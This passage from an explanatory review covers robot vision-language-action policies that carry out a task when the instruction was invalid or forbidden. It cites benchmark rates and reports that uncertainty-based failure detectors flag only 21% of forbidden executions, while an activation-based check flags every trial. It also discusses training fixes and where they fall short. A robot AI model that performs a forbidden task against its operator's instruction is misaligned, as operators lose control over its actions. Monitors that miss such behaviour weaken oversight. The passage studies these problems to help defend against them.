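VLA models don't generally plan in this way, but greater skill can have a similar effect. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, the three policies that were best at valid tasks also completed the original task most often when the instruction was invalid. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 98.3% of valid trials and completed the original task in 71.1% of invalid ones. The less capable OpenVLA did so in 78.7% and 22.5%, respectively. These policies differ in many ways besides skill, so the comparison doesn't show that skill caused the difference, but it does show that a developer could raise a policy's ordinary success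 rate without making it more responsive to its instructions.

The distinction also affects monitoring. Failure detectors typically estimate whether a robot will fail at its task, so they can miss a robot that is succeeding at a forbidden one. In Srivastava and Aqlan's trials, a detector based on the model's uncertainty flagged only 21% of the forbidden executions. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction. They also tried reading the intended task from the network's activations and comparing it with the tasks the operator allowed. This method flagged all 95 forbidden executions, but also all 25 trials in which the robot completed nothing, so it worked no better than searching the instruction for "not".

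If these failures are goal misgeneralization, adding training examples that distinguish the intended goal from competing goals may help. Emukpere and colleagues propose another option, a training signal that penalises the robot for choosing the wrong object even when it handles that object well.

Such fixes may cover only the distinctions developers think to include. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 to stay still when the instruction was blank, neutral or random letters. In 1,800 episodes where the instruction was blank, "do something" or "xxx", the fine-tuned policies never completed a task, though the arm sometimes drifted. But when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes.
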